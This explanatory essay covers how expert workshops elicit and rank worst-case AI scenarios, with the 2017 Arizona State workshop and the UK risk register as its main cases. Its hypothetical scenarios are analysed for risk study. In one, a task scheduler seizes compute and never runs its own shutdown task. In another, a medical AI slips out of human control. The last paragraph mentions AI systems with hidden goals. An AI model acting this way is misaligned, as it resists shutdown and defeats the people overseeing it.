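# How expert workshops collect, select and rank worst-case AI scenarios

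## What a worst-case scenario workshop is for

A worst-case scenario workshop brings specialists together to describe the most harmful outcomes that a technology could realistically produce. The participants usually pick a few outcomes to discuss more closely, and some workshops also rank them. Military planners and nuclear engineers developed the elements of this format between the 1950s and the 1970s, and researchers have since applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Arizona State University held a workshop on harmful AI outcomes in February 2017, and University College London held one on AI and crime in February 2019. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three rounds of questionnaires that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Such exercises usually produce an account of what could go wrong, with only a rough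 idea of how probable each item is, rather than a forecast.

A primary school's day trip to the beach can illustrate the basic terms. A *scenario* is a described sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to an outcome: a group walks round the headland at low tide, the sea comes in behind them, and the lifeguards reach them too late. "Drowning" alone is not a scenario, because it doesn't describe how anyone came to be in the water. *Severity* is how much harm a scenario would cause if it happened. *Likelihood* is the probability that it happens within a stated period, called the *time horizon*. Here, that period is one day. A *worst-case scenario* is the most harmful scenario that still meets the organisers' rules on realism and time, so a meteorite landing on the beach would not count. *Expert elicitation* is any formal procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' judgements.

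A *hazard* is a source of danger. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguished it from a risk using the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They wrote that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like, but never zero. They counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road round the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. This is a fair reason to write down bad outcomes even before anyone can quantify them.

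### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later illustrated one row with a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01% and causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. As the example shows, *x* need not be a single number.

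TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the triplets alongside a shorter definition that many people use, in which risk is probability multiplied by consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter one misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, but a sensible planner would prepare for them differently. The objection matters especially for worst-case scenarios, which are rare and severe, because multiplying by a low probability hides how severe they are.

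A worst-case workshop mainly fills in the first column of the table, the list of scenarios. Participants are asked for the worst outcomes, so the consequences *x* are already severe, and the rule on realism requires only that the probability *p* not be negligible. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick defined a hazard as the same table without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. By that definition, a workshop that stops at severe and credible scenarios has described hazards but has not yet measured a risk. This is still useful, because nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario that is missing from the table.

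No procedure can prove that the list of scenarios in the first column is complete. Possible scenarios are infinite in number, every list is finite, and the dangerous scenario may be one that nobody thought of. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents raised this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick took it seriously. The first of their two replies was that every alternative to building reactors has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. That is true, but the missing part may be much larger for an unfamiliar technology than for a familiar one.

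Their other reply was to add a row for "other", covering everything not yet on the list, and to estimate its probability like any other. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in this row has happened so far. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If a kind of accident happens at a steady rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For an accident that happens once in twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in five years is 78%, so five years without one prove very little. Over 500 years of combined experience across many similar plants, the chance is below one in ten billion.

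The calculation is less reassuring for AI than for power stations, because the record is short and it is hard to justify assuming a steady rate while the systems keep changing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that general-purpose systems can fail in ways that are hard to list, and that rapid gains in ability can suddenly shift the probabilities. An "other" row is still worth including in a list of AI scenarios, but an honest entry for its likelihood would be close to "unknown".

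### Why organisers turn to experts

A school planning a beach trip could look up accident statistics to estimate the risk of a coach crash. Kaplan and Garrick used *frequency* only for numbers like these, which come from repeated trials, and *probability* for a degree of confidence. An unprecedented harm has no frequency record, so workshop organisers have to rely on confidence, and they ask the people whose confidence seems best informed.

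Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, classed expert judgement as opinion, which has more evidence behind it than speculation but less than knowledge. Any given opinion has a reasonable chance of being false. Pooling helps with numerical estimates, because the median of a group's answers is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. But Dalkey also noted that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one member, so a great deal depends on how the organisers combine the members' judgements. He tested this on 14 groups of university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate, while repeated anonymous questionnaires made them more accurate. Between rounds, members saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. This questionnaire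 procedure is the *Delphi method*, and many later versions also circulate the experts' reasons.

Dalkey's questions came from almanacs and had known answers, unlike questions about an event that has never occurred. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on, so organisers need experts most where their judgements are hardest to check. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's average probabilities as summaries of belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

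Finding scenarios requires less of an expert than estimating probabilities does. A suggestion is useful if the scenario is possible and nobody else thought of it. A lifeguard who knows where the current runs can suggest one without being good with percentages, and so can a coach driver who knows the car park. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, but still allowed that it might have some value as an informal aid to thinking.

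### Four products that look alike

Exercises of this sort can yield four different things.

| Product | What it contains | On the school trip |
|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Things that could happen, in no particular order | The tide cuts off a group; a pupil has an allergic reaction; the coach crashes |
| Ranking | The same things in order of concern | The tide comes first, the allergic reaction second |
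| Probability forecast | A number for a defined event and period | A 1 in 500 chance that a pupil goes to hospital that day |
| Exercise | People practising their response | Staff count the pupils while one of them hides |

Lists, rankings, forecasts and exercises all exist for AI. Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled a list of 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Saeri and colleagues started from that list and ranked 24 categories of risk by severity, though their experts also supplied probabilities. For a forecast, they cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Exercises have older roots. Olaf Helmer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California, favoured "operational games", in which experts act out the parts of decision-makers. In a passage that the Institute for the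 Future's *Our Future History* reproduces, he argued that facing an intelligent opponent forces even a narrow specialist to consider matters that would not normally influence his opinion.

Readers can be misled if they mistake one workshop product for another. A scenario's place on a list means that somebody thought it possible and bad enough to mention. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the school of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, says that a scenario is not a device for prediction, and that an unrealistic one can still help a discussion, if only by showing why it is unrealistic. A ranking doesn't show how likely a scenario is either. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that qualitative assessments produce adjectives and comparisons, such as one risk being bigger than another, and the bigger risk may still be tiny. The organiser of an exercise may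 well choose a scenario because it will strain the staff, regardless of its likelihood. Some researchers build probability models on top of scenarios, but that is separate work that needs its own data.

### Where the methods came from

Scenario writing and the Delphi method both came out of RAND, which did research for the US Air Force. The screenwriter Leo Rosten, who worked there, borrowed the word "scenario" from Hollywood, where it meant an outline for a proposed film, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024). Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces the planning method to Kahn and his associates in the 1950s, who laid out alternative paths to nuclear war to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Invented cases partly made up for the shortage of real ones. But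 the client usually named the crisis in advance and the writer worked backwards from it, a weakness DeWeerd (1973) described in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Helmer introduced repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds narrowed the range to 167 to 360. The report stayed secret for ten years before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the procedure in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers typically narrow in this way. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy,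 though, and nobody has been able to check the bomb estimate.

The nuclear industry used a more mechanical method. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident, and he proposed using fault trees. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The team also used event trees, which start from an initial failure and work forwards through each safety system that may or may not work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Commission, wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they knew how to do one. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)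 took three years and cost $3 million. By the NRC's own account, the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the limited data could support. Fierce criticism led the NRC to disavow the summary, and according to its history page *Reactor Safety Study*, a later reactor accident saved the work from irrelevance. Fault trees assume that engineers can specify a machine's parts and failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, which leaves much of the search for scenarios to people in workshops.

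### The stages, on a day at the beach

A workshop can have up to five stages: entry rules, collection, shortlisting, ranking and panel discussion. A workshop on the risks of a school trip to the beach can include all five. Kaplan advised starting any risk assessment with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. So the head teacher writes down that the coach leaves at half past eight, the pupils stay between two flags on the sand, and everyone is home by five.

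The next step is to set rules for which scenarios to include. A scenario must start after the coach leaves and finish before the parents collect their children. It must be possible at this beach with these adults, and it must end with a child in hospital or worse. These rules exclude a forgotten packed lunch, which isn't severe enough, and a shark attack, which isn't realistic on this coast.

To collect scenarios, the head teacher asks the class teachers, the coach driver, a lifeguard and a parent who works as a nurse to write them down before hearing one another's. They submit nineteen, and only the nurse mentions that the ice-cream van sells nuts. To shortlist a manageable number, the organisers merge four accounts of the tide into one, drop two entries that break the rules, and keep three scenarios: the tide, the allergic reaction and a coach crash.

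The group ranks these by scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. The crash gets 5 and 1, the tide 5 and 2, and the allergic reaction 4 and 3. If the school multiplies the scores, the allergic reaction ranks first with 12, followed by the tide with 10 and the crash with 5. If it ranks by severity alone, the allergic reaction comes last. The same scores can therefore produce different rankings, depending on how the school uses them.

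The panel discussion works through one scenario in detail, and the school chooses the tide. Half the panel looks for ways the day could get worse. They find that nobody plans to count the pupils after lunch and that the only list of names will be on the coach, parked a mile away. The other half looks for ways to prevent the accident or limit the harm, and proposes a printed tide table, a count every half-hour and a second copy of the list. The school can adopt all of these without agreeing on whether the likelihood should be rated 2 or 3.

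## One workshop from start to finish: Arizona State University, February 2017

On the last weekend of February 2017, some 40 scientists, security specialists and policy experts met at Arizona State University in Tempe for a workshop called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes", to work through the worst things AI might realistically do. The organisers were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist who directed the university's Origins Project. Tallinn and Elon Musk funded it. Bloomberg covered the event, and TechCentral republished its article. The best evidence about the procedure is an email to the participants and a 20-page programme. Both are public because Krauss forwarded them to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the US Department of Justice included them in its *Epstein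 Library*.

The Origins Project's final list of attendees, *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017), has 29 participants and nine observers, most of whom came from the university, so the figure of 40 is roughly right. Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David McAllester contributed material but could not attend. Four participants worked at Microsoft Research. Others came from OpenAI, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and NATO's cyber defence centre, and several came from institutes that study threats to human survival.

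Krauss told Bloomberg that planning had begun about two years earlier, and that some of the project's gloomier backers had found Horvitz too positive about AI. Horvitz justified the workshop by arguing that the public would not trust AI until people had aired every concern about it.

### The homework

Before the meeting, the organisers asked participants to submit a worst-case scenario. TechCentral reported that entries had to be realistic, meaning they relied on technology that already existed or appeared possible, and had to be set five to 25 years in the future. Counting from 2017, that is 2022 to 2042.

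This rule is loose because whether a technology "appears possible" depends on who judges it, and the person submitting the entry judged it first. As reported, the rule also had no threshold for severity, and none for likelihood beyond realism.

The five-year minimum doesn't seem to have excluded much, since the technique in a scenario often existed already and only the scale of the harm was years away. Bloomberg said many of the scenarios needed little imagination, because people were already using technology to sway elections and AI-assisted cyberattacks were at least technically possible. Horvitz mentioned research on making a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

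The wording of the call is not public. In the programme, the entry on cybersecurity has headings for the source of the threat, its persistence, how easily people could observe it and its time frame. These headings may come from a form that entrants filled in, but the other five entries don't have them.

### From submissions to six topics

Four days before the meeting, Amelia Huggins, the Origins Project's executive director, emailed the participants on behalf of all three organisers to explain how they had used the participants' homework (Krauss and Huggins, 2017, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*). The organisers had combined the write-ups with "other inputs", including their own reflections, into six areas. Each area covered a class of adverse outcomes, and the organisers attached one particular outcome to each. They admitted that some of the descriptions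 were more specific than others.

TechCentral's press account sounds more like a competition, in which the entrants with the "winning" nightmares led the panels. The University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop* describes a less competitive process, in which participants devised scenarios and the organisers selected several, including one on stock-market manipulation by the Michigan computer scientist Michael Wellman. Krauss and Huggins mentioned no winners and wrote that the organisers had assigned a chair to each topic "based on our sense for interests and backgrounds".

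These accounts can be reconciled, since writing up a scenario on a topic shows an interest in it. The programme, the Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the main contributors to each topic, and five of the six chairs are listed under the topic they chaired. The exception is Bart Selman of Cornell University, who chaired the session on war. The main contributors listed for that topic were Horvitz, Musk and Russell. Musk and Russell were absent, and Horvitz was on one of the teams.

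"Winning" is still misleading, because most of the topics did not come from a single entry. The cybersecurity topic has six named contributors "and others". Wellman is the only person named for the finance topic, which makes him the closest to an outright winner. Horvitz, an organiser, contributed to two of the six topics. Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, contributed to three each. In its account of the weekend, CSER also thanked Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the wider AI safety community for their input. The pool therefore included ideas from people who never attended, and some entries were probably not independent.

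Neither the number of submissions nor the list of rejected ones is public, so readers cannot know what the organisers left out. The six topics may have been the worst of a large pool, or they may have covered nearly everything that people sent in.

### Teams and timetable

Each topic had a red team and a blue team of four or five people. Both teams only argued, whereas in many fields a red team attacks a real system to test it. Krauss and Huggins asked the red team for specific ways to make the outcome more damaging, longer-lasting or harder to stop. The blue team had to find ways to prevent the outcome, make it less likely or reduce the damage. The email listed designs, policies, regulation and treaties as possible places to look. The blue team also had to consider what evidence might give an early warning.

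The organisers said they had put everyone on teams for two topics, but the programme differs slightly. It lists each chair on one team for somebody else's topic, the physicist Frank Wilczek on three teams, and two participants on only one.

Most people also argued the same side every time. Of the 21 participants who sat on more than one team and were not chairs, eight were always red, seven were always blue and six changed colour. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, was red twice, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was blue twice. The organisers did not explain this pattern. They may have assigned people to the roles they thought would suit them, but as a result most of them never had to argue against the position they had just taken.

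Preparation began before the panels met. The organisers asked the chairs to circulate their presentations by Thursday evening. On Friday, the six topic groups took turns to meet for half an hour each, and they could carry on after dinner. The panels themselves filled Saturday and Sunday morning. Every topic had the same timetable:

| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The chair presents the scenario | 10 |
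| Blue team comments | 15 |
| Red team comments | 15 |
| Open discussion among all participants | 45 |

This comes to 85 minutes a topic, or eight and a half hours for all six, and more than half of that was open discussion. Unusually, the defending blue team spoke before the attacking red team, so it had to respond to the chair's version of the scenario before hearing how the red team would make things worse. The red team could then criticise the proposed defences, and the blue team could reply only in the open discussion. No time was scheduled for scoring or voting.

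The sessions were private, but the organisers also appeared in public on the Saturday evening. ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* advertised a debate between Krauss, Horvitz and Tallinn in the university's Gammage Auditorium, with tickets from $12 to $45. Krauss said the debate was not meant to generate fear of the future.

### The six scenarios

| Topic | Chair | Adverse outcome | Dates given |
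|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Michael Wellman | Trading systems deceive other traders on a scale that damages the markets | None |
| Democracy, information and identity | Shahar Avin | Personalised persuasion and forged media leave people with no agreed version of events | 2030 for convincing forged emails; about 15 years for related abilities |
| War and peace | Bart Selman | A false signal starts a large war because nobody has time to check it | None |
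| Cybersecurity | Kathleen Fisher | Autonomous military software spreads to civilian networks | Under 15 years |
| Goals and side effects | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | A task scheduler takes over a company's computers | None |
| Deep societal influences | Gireeja Ranade | Medical advisers come to govern how people live | 2030, 2040 and 2050 |

Wellman and his fellow contributors explained why the danger exists in finance, but their entry is barely a scenario. Markets are almost entirely electronic, prices move too fast for people to follow, and the rewards for a good trade are large, so firms have strong reasons to take slow humans out of the decision. The same conditions reward deception. Manipulators already mislead other traders by hand, and software could do it faster, in many places at once, while adapting to avoid detection. The entry stops there, although the panel's first task was to say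 what the costly scenarios would be and when they might happen. The reading list included *The Fear Index*, a thriller by Robert Harris.

The democracy entry has the opposite problem, since it contains several scenarios of very different scale. One possibility was that two colleagues might open the same Wikipedia article and read slightly different versions, each adjusted to influence its reader. Another was that by 2030 anyone could produce a four-paragraph email that read as if a close friend had written it. The most extreme was that systems might persuade and control whole populations on their own. The "sample trajectory", however, is quite modest. Targeted advertising makes money while publishers struggle, so publishers let brokers customise their content in return for a share of the revenue. Nobody can check billions of versions of an advert, and some of them seriously harm a minority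 of readers, especially poorer ones. This chain of events is plausible, but the outcome is far less severe than the loss of freedom of thought that the contributors warned about in their summary.

In the war scenario, armed forces competing to react faster tend to remove human oversight, while AI makes it easier to fake a leader's statement or signs of an attack. A military system might then respond to a false alarm before anyone has checked it. The alarm could be a mistake, or a third party could have planted it to start a war. The contributors noted that a 2012 US Department of Defense directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but they doubted that the requirement would survive the pressure for speed.

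The cybersecurity scenario concerns software that a state builds to operate inside an enemy's networks without instructions from its makers. It acts on limited information, so it can misjudge what it finds. If it spreads to civilian networks, it could disrupt a flight control centre or a stock exchange by mistake, and removing it might be prohibitively expensive. The contributors expected to see such software in less than 15 years. Their evidence was a DARPA contest between automated security systems in August 2016. The winning system then came last in a tournament against human teams, but the contributors noted that early chess programs had also been worse than people.

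### The task scheduler

Ó hÉigeartaigh's topic started from an abstract argument that the programme attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to it, an advanced system could have almost any goal, but systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as more resources and their own continued operation. One proposed safeguard is to limit the resources a system can reach. The scenario describes how that safeguard might fail in an ordinary company.

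A large technology company wants to run its data centres more efficiently. The work consists of many separate tasks, and a scheduler decides which machine runs which task. The team in charge replaces the old scheduler with a reinforcement-learning package, which is software that improves by trial and error against a numerical target. Its inputs are the current load on each machine, the queue of tasks with their priorities, and records of how long earlier tasks took. Its output is an assignment of tasks to machines. Its target is to minimise execution time weighted by priority, which can be written as:

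L = Σ wᵢtᵢ

Here *w* is the priority of a task and *t* is the time it takes. A delay to an urgent task therefore counts more than the same delay to a trivial one.

The team tests the scheduler on a single cluster of dedicated machines, where it performs well, and then deploys it across the company. After a few months the scheduler starts to run out of memory. An infrastructure engineer makes a routine change, switching it from a fixed amount of capacity to a setting that gives it more machines when it is busy. But the scheduler's own learning also runs as a set of tasks, and the scheduler now controls how many machines those tasks receive. It creates more and more learning tasks and gives them very high priority.

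The contributors added a further step, which they labelled a "stretch", in which the engineers notice what is happening and launch a task to shut the scheduler down. That task joins the queue, and the scheduler never assigns it to a machine. The company can only recover its computers by switching off each server by hand, and some are in remote places.

This is a good scenario for a workshop because every decision in it is one a competent person might make. The fault is that the command to stop the software has to go through the software itself. The software doesn't need to be conscious, brilliant or afraid of being switched off for this to be a problem. A blue team could have proposed the obvious remedy of keeping the off switch outside the scheduler's control.

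A sceptic could object that each new task the scheduler creates adds a term to the sum *L*, which the scheduler is supposed to reduce. The contributors answered that extra computing power makes the scheduler better at its job, but this only works while the new tasks save more time on users' work than they take. A scheduler that has crowded out most of the users' work is long past that point and is doing badly by its own target. The crowding out could still happen if the software had learned a bad habit, or if the engineers had measured an average, which a flood of quick, high-priority tasks would lower. The story depends on something of this kind, but the programme doesn't mention either possibility.

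The outcome is also less severe than the abstract worry behind it. The topic's full heading included "Runaway Resource Monopoly" and "Self-Improvement, Shift of Objectives", but the story ends with an expensive outage and some staff travelling to distant data centres. If the company rents out its computers, as Amazon does, its customers suffer too. The contributors made the scenario more realistic by describing familiar technology, but this removed most of the catastrophe.

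### The medical adviser

The last topic was people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Gireeja Ranade of Microsoft Research, who chaired the session, contributed the main example. It is the longest story in the programme, and almost nothing in it goes wrong in the usual sense.

Doctors are short of time, so technology companies sell them an assistant called AI-consult. A device in the consulting room listens to the conversation, compares it with the patient's records and the doctor's history of successes and failures, and offers advice. Early versions show the advice on a screen, but the makers find that consultations go better when the device speaks aloud, as though a third person were in the room. Insurers like it because claims fall while premiums stay high, and the US government likes it because health improves and costs fall. Some traditional providers lobby against it and run advertisements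 about the importance of human contact, but the benefits are too obvious and several of these providers collapse.

By 2030, AI-consult can read body language and has access to patients' genetic profiles, purchases, finances, social media and movements. It has similar data about doctors, following a series of court cases in which lawyers showed that analysing a doctor's mental and physical state could have prevented serious harm to patients. New laws make access to the data compulsory and obstruction illegal. The system's treatment plans are now far better than those of human doctors, but experts can no longer see how it reaches them. When a handful of patients die because of its decisions, the courts rule that the benefit to humanity outweighs the risk to individuals. Some legal analysts suggest that slowing the system's development could be a crime.

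By 2040, AI-consult has begun to influence what people do and believe in order to make them healthier. Nobody is sure whether its makers designed it to do this. Obesity, stress and infant mortality fall, so serious objections have no effect. By 2050, systems descended from AI-consult govern healthcare and daily habits across the United States and much of the world. Their advice is opaque, and humans no longer control it directly or transparently. Most people live longer, healthier and happier lives as a result.

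The contributors then listed some remaining concerns. People who opt out of the system have much worse health than everyone else. There also seem to be fewer people with mental and physical disabilities than expected, and hardly anyone can investigate why because AI-consult controls the health data. The programme gives no explanation.

The final stage, in 2050, is 33 years after the workshop and eight years past the reported limit. The stages in 2030 and 2040 are within it. Perhaps the organisers applied the limit to the start of a scenario, or perhaps they liked this one enough to make an exception. Either way, the limit was not a strict filter. The final stage is important because the loss of control is only complete then, whereas in 2040 people can still argue about the system's influence, at least in principle.

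Severity is also hard to judge here. Ranade's future has fewer deaths and less illness than the present, so it counts as an adverse outcome only for someone who puts a high value on people understanding and controlling the decisions that shape their lives.

### What the panels concluded

Bloomberg described the results of two panels. In the cybersecurity panel, the blue team argued that an advanced attack would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team replied that attackers could disguise the activity as something innocent. John Launchbury, who directed one of DARPA's offices, said that the blue team had not done well, but he was on the red team for that topic and so was not a neutral judge.

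In the finance session, the blue team suggested treating manipulators like malicious software and recognising them from a database of known attacks. Wellman thought this could be useful. It would probably catch people who reuse old tricks, but a database of past attacks is weakest against software that adapts to escape known detection methods, which was part of Wellman's own topic.

CSER reported that the participants had found several areas of overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity that deserve more study, and that they saw room for new regulation in fields such as automated finance and healthcare. The healthcare suggestion is hard to reconcile with Ranade's story, in which legislators and judges do more than anyone to entrench the system. Regulators would have to act before the system's benefits made regulation unpopular. Launchbury hoped that the presence of policy specialists would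 lead to agreements on cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops. Krauss, who also chaired the board of sponsors of the group behind the Doomsday Clock, said the workshop had informed his thinking about whether to move the clock closer to midnight. He added that some apparently cataclysmic things "may turn out to be just fine".

The workshop produced six scenarios and a set of arguments about them, but there is no sign that anyone ranked the scenarios. The email, the programme, Bloomberg's report and CSER's account contain no scoring rule, probabilities or order of concern, and the numbering of the topics from one to six does not seem to be a ranking.

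Krauss told Bloomberg that the Origins Project planned to release materials from the closed sessions and might hold further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. No published report of the workshop appears to exist. The organisers wrote the programme before the panels met, so it contains the questions they put to the participants but not the answers. There is little or no public record of the answers for four of the six topics.

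## Deciding what counts as realistic, and how far ahead to look

The Arizona organisers wanted the worst outcomes that AI could realistically produce. Without the word "realistically", every participant could have submitted the same scenario, human extinction. Anyone can make a terrible scenario worse, so "worst case" is meaningful only once the organisers set a limit. The limit they choose determines much of what ends up on the list.

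### Places to draw the line

Many organisers start with the technology. The Arizona rule accepted anything that existed or appeared possible. A workshop at the University of Oxford in the same month was stricter. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the report from that workshop, considered only AI that was already available, at least as an early research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. Anyone can check whether a demonstration exists, but the rule was less strict than it looks because deciding what is plausible within five years still involves guessing.

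Brundage and colleagues also limited their report to harm caused by somebody using AI, or tampering with an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. This excluded mass unemployment and other indirect effects. It also excluded dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as developers who neglect safety as they race each other, or a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called these threats real, important and urgent, but beyond the report's scope.

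Three of its contributors, Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Dario Amodei, also took part in the Arizona workshop, where such scenarios were welcome. The Oxford rule would have excluded Arizona's task scheduler and medical adviser scenarios, since nobody in either attacks anyone. It would have allowed only the version of the war scenario in which a third party plants the false alarm.

Organisers can instead insist on a causal path with no unexplained step. A reader asks, at each point in the scenario, what makes the next thing happen. Most of Ranade's medical adviser scenario passes, because the insurers, judges and legislators all have understandable motives. It fails near the end, where there are fewer disabled people than expected and nobody knows why. This test needs no numbers, but a patient writer can make almost any outcome pass by adding steps, and each extra step makes the complete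 story less likely. If a path has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a 35% chance of happening.

A scenario's probability depends on how finely somebody describes it, so setting a minimum probability is less rigorous than it sounds. On the school trip, "the tide cuts off a group" might have a chance of 1 in 200. "The tide cuts off six pupils at ten past two" has a far smaller chance, although it could be the same accident. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, organisers would keep the vague entry and reject the precise one, when most want the opposite. The floor only makes sense for a class of similar events, and somebody has to decide how wide that class is.

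The last common limit is a minimum level of harm. It varies enormously, so readers can't interpret a probability of "catastrophe" without knowing how much harm the experts had in mind. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* describes an Australian exercise in which experts judged it 40–50% likely that AI would give people access to dangerous capabilities within five years. They expected this to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion of economic damage, a year in Australia. The 2026 Delphi study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required about 800 million, and Saeri and colleagues gave this difference as a reason its participants' probabilities were lower than their own panel's.

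### The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario

The British government has a working procedure for making these choices. Its National Risk Register is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

Every entry in the UK's National Risk Register is a *reasonable worst-case scenario*. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition, defines this as the "worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk", once assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. The aim is to keep planning proportionate. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps the definition almost unchanged and adds that each listed risk would have a national impact, which in effect sets a minimum level of harm. The river flooding scenario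 is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a new pandemic, half the population falls ill.

The department responsible for a risk works out the scenario with experts. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, and panels from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the result. The estimate falls into one of five bands:

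| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

The lowest band has no minimum probability, so these scores do not exclude anything. Officials exclude variations earlier, when they decide which are too unlikely to write down, and the Cabinet Office account gives no number for that decision. It does explain that the top band starts as low as 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. Ministers sometimes overlook this. For example, Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, described the register's risks as "likely to occur over the next two-five years".

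His range of two to five years reflects two assessment periods. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyberattacks because, according to the UK Government guide, these threats can change much more quickly. Officials also estimate malicious risks differently, weighing what attackers intend against what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are.

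In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a reasonable worst-case scenario is one row of the risk table chosen to represent many. Officials could have picked a milder flood with a higher probability, or a worse one with a lower probability. Where flooding appears on the final chart therefore depends on both how dangerous floods are and which flood the officials chose.

### Where AI appears in the register

The register's entry rule that matters most for AI is that a risk must be *acute*, meaning a distinct event that needs an emergency response. The government treats AI mainly as a *chronic* risk, a continuous problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI, biodiversity loss and the changing nature of terrorism.

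AI therefore appears in the register mostly as part of other risks. The 2026 edition has new entries for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure". According to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and more efficient, and let less skilled attackers carry them out. In the water scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises it, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take months. The scenario is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the software, so AI changes only its likelihood.

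That approach works for harms that already have an entry, but has no obvious place for a new kind of harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the 2023 edition left AI out of the acute risks, although AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The 2026 guide does not list loss of control among the new entries.

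Other officials were writing about that. A week before the register came out, Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported on five futures from the Government Office for Science, all running to 2030. In the fifth, AI systems outperform human experts at almost every mental task from 2029. They have hidden goals picked up in training and have gained significant control over critical systems. The government describes all five as plausible but not as predictions.

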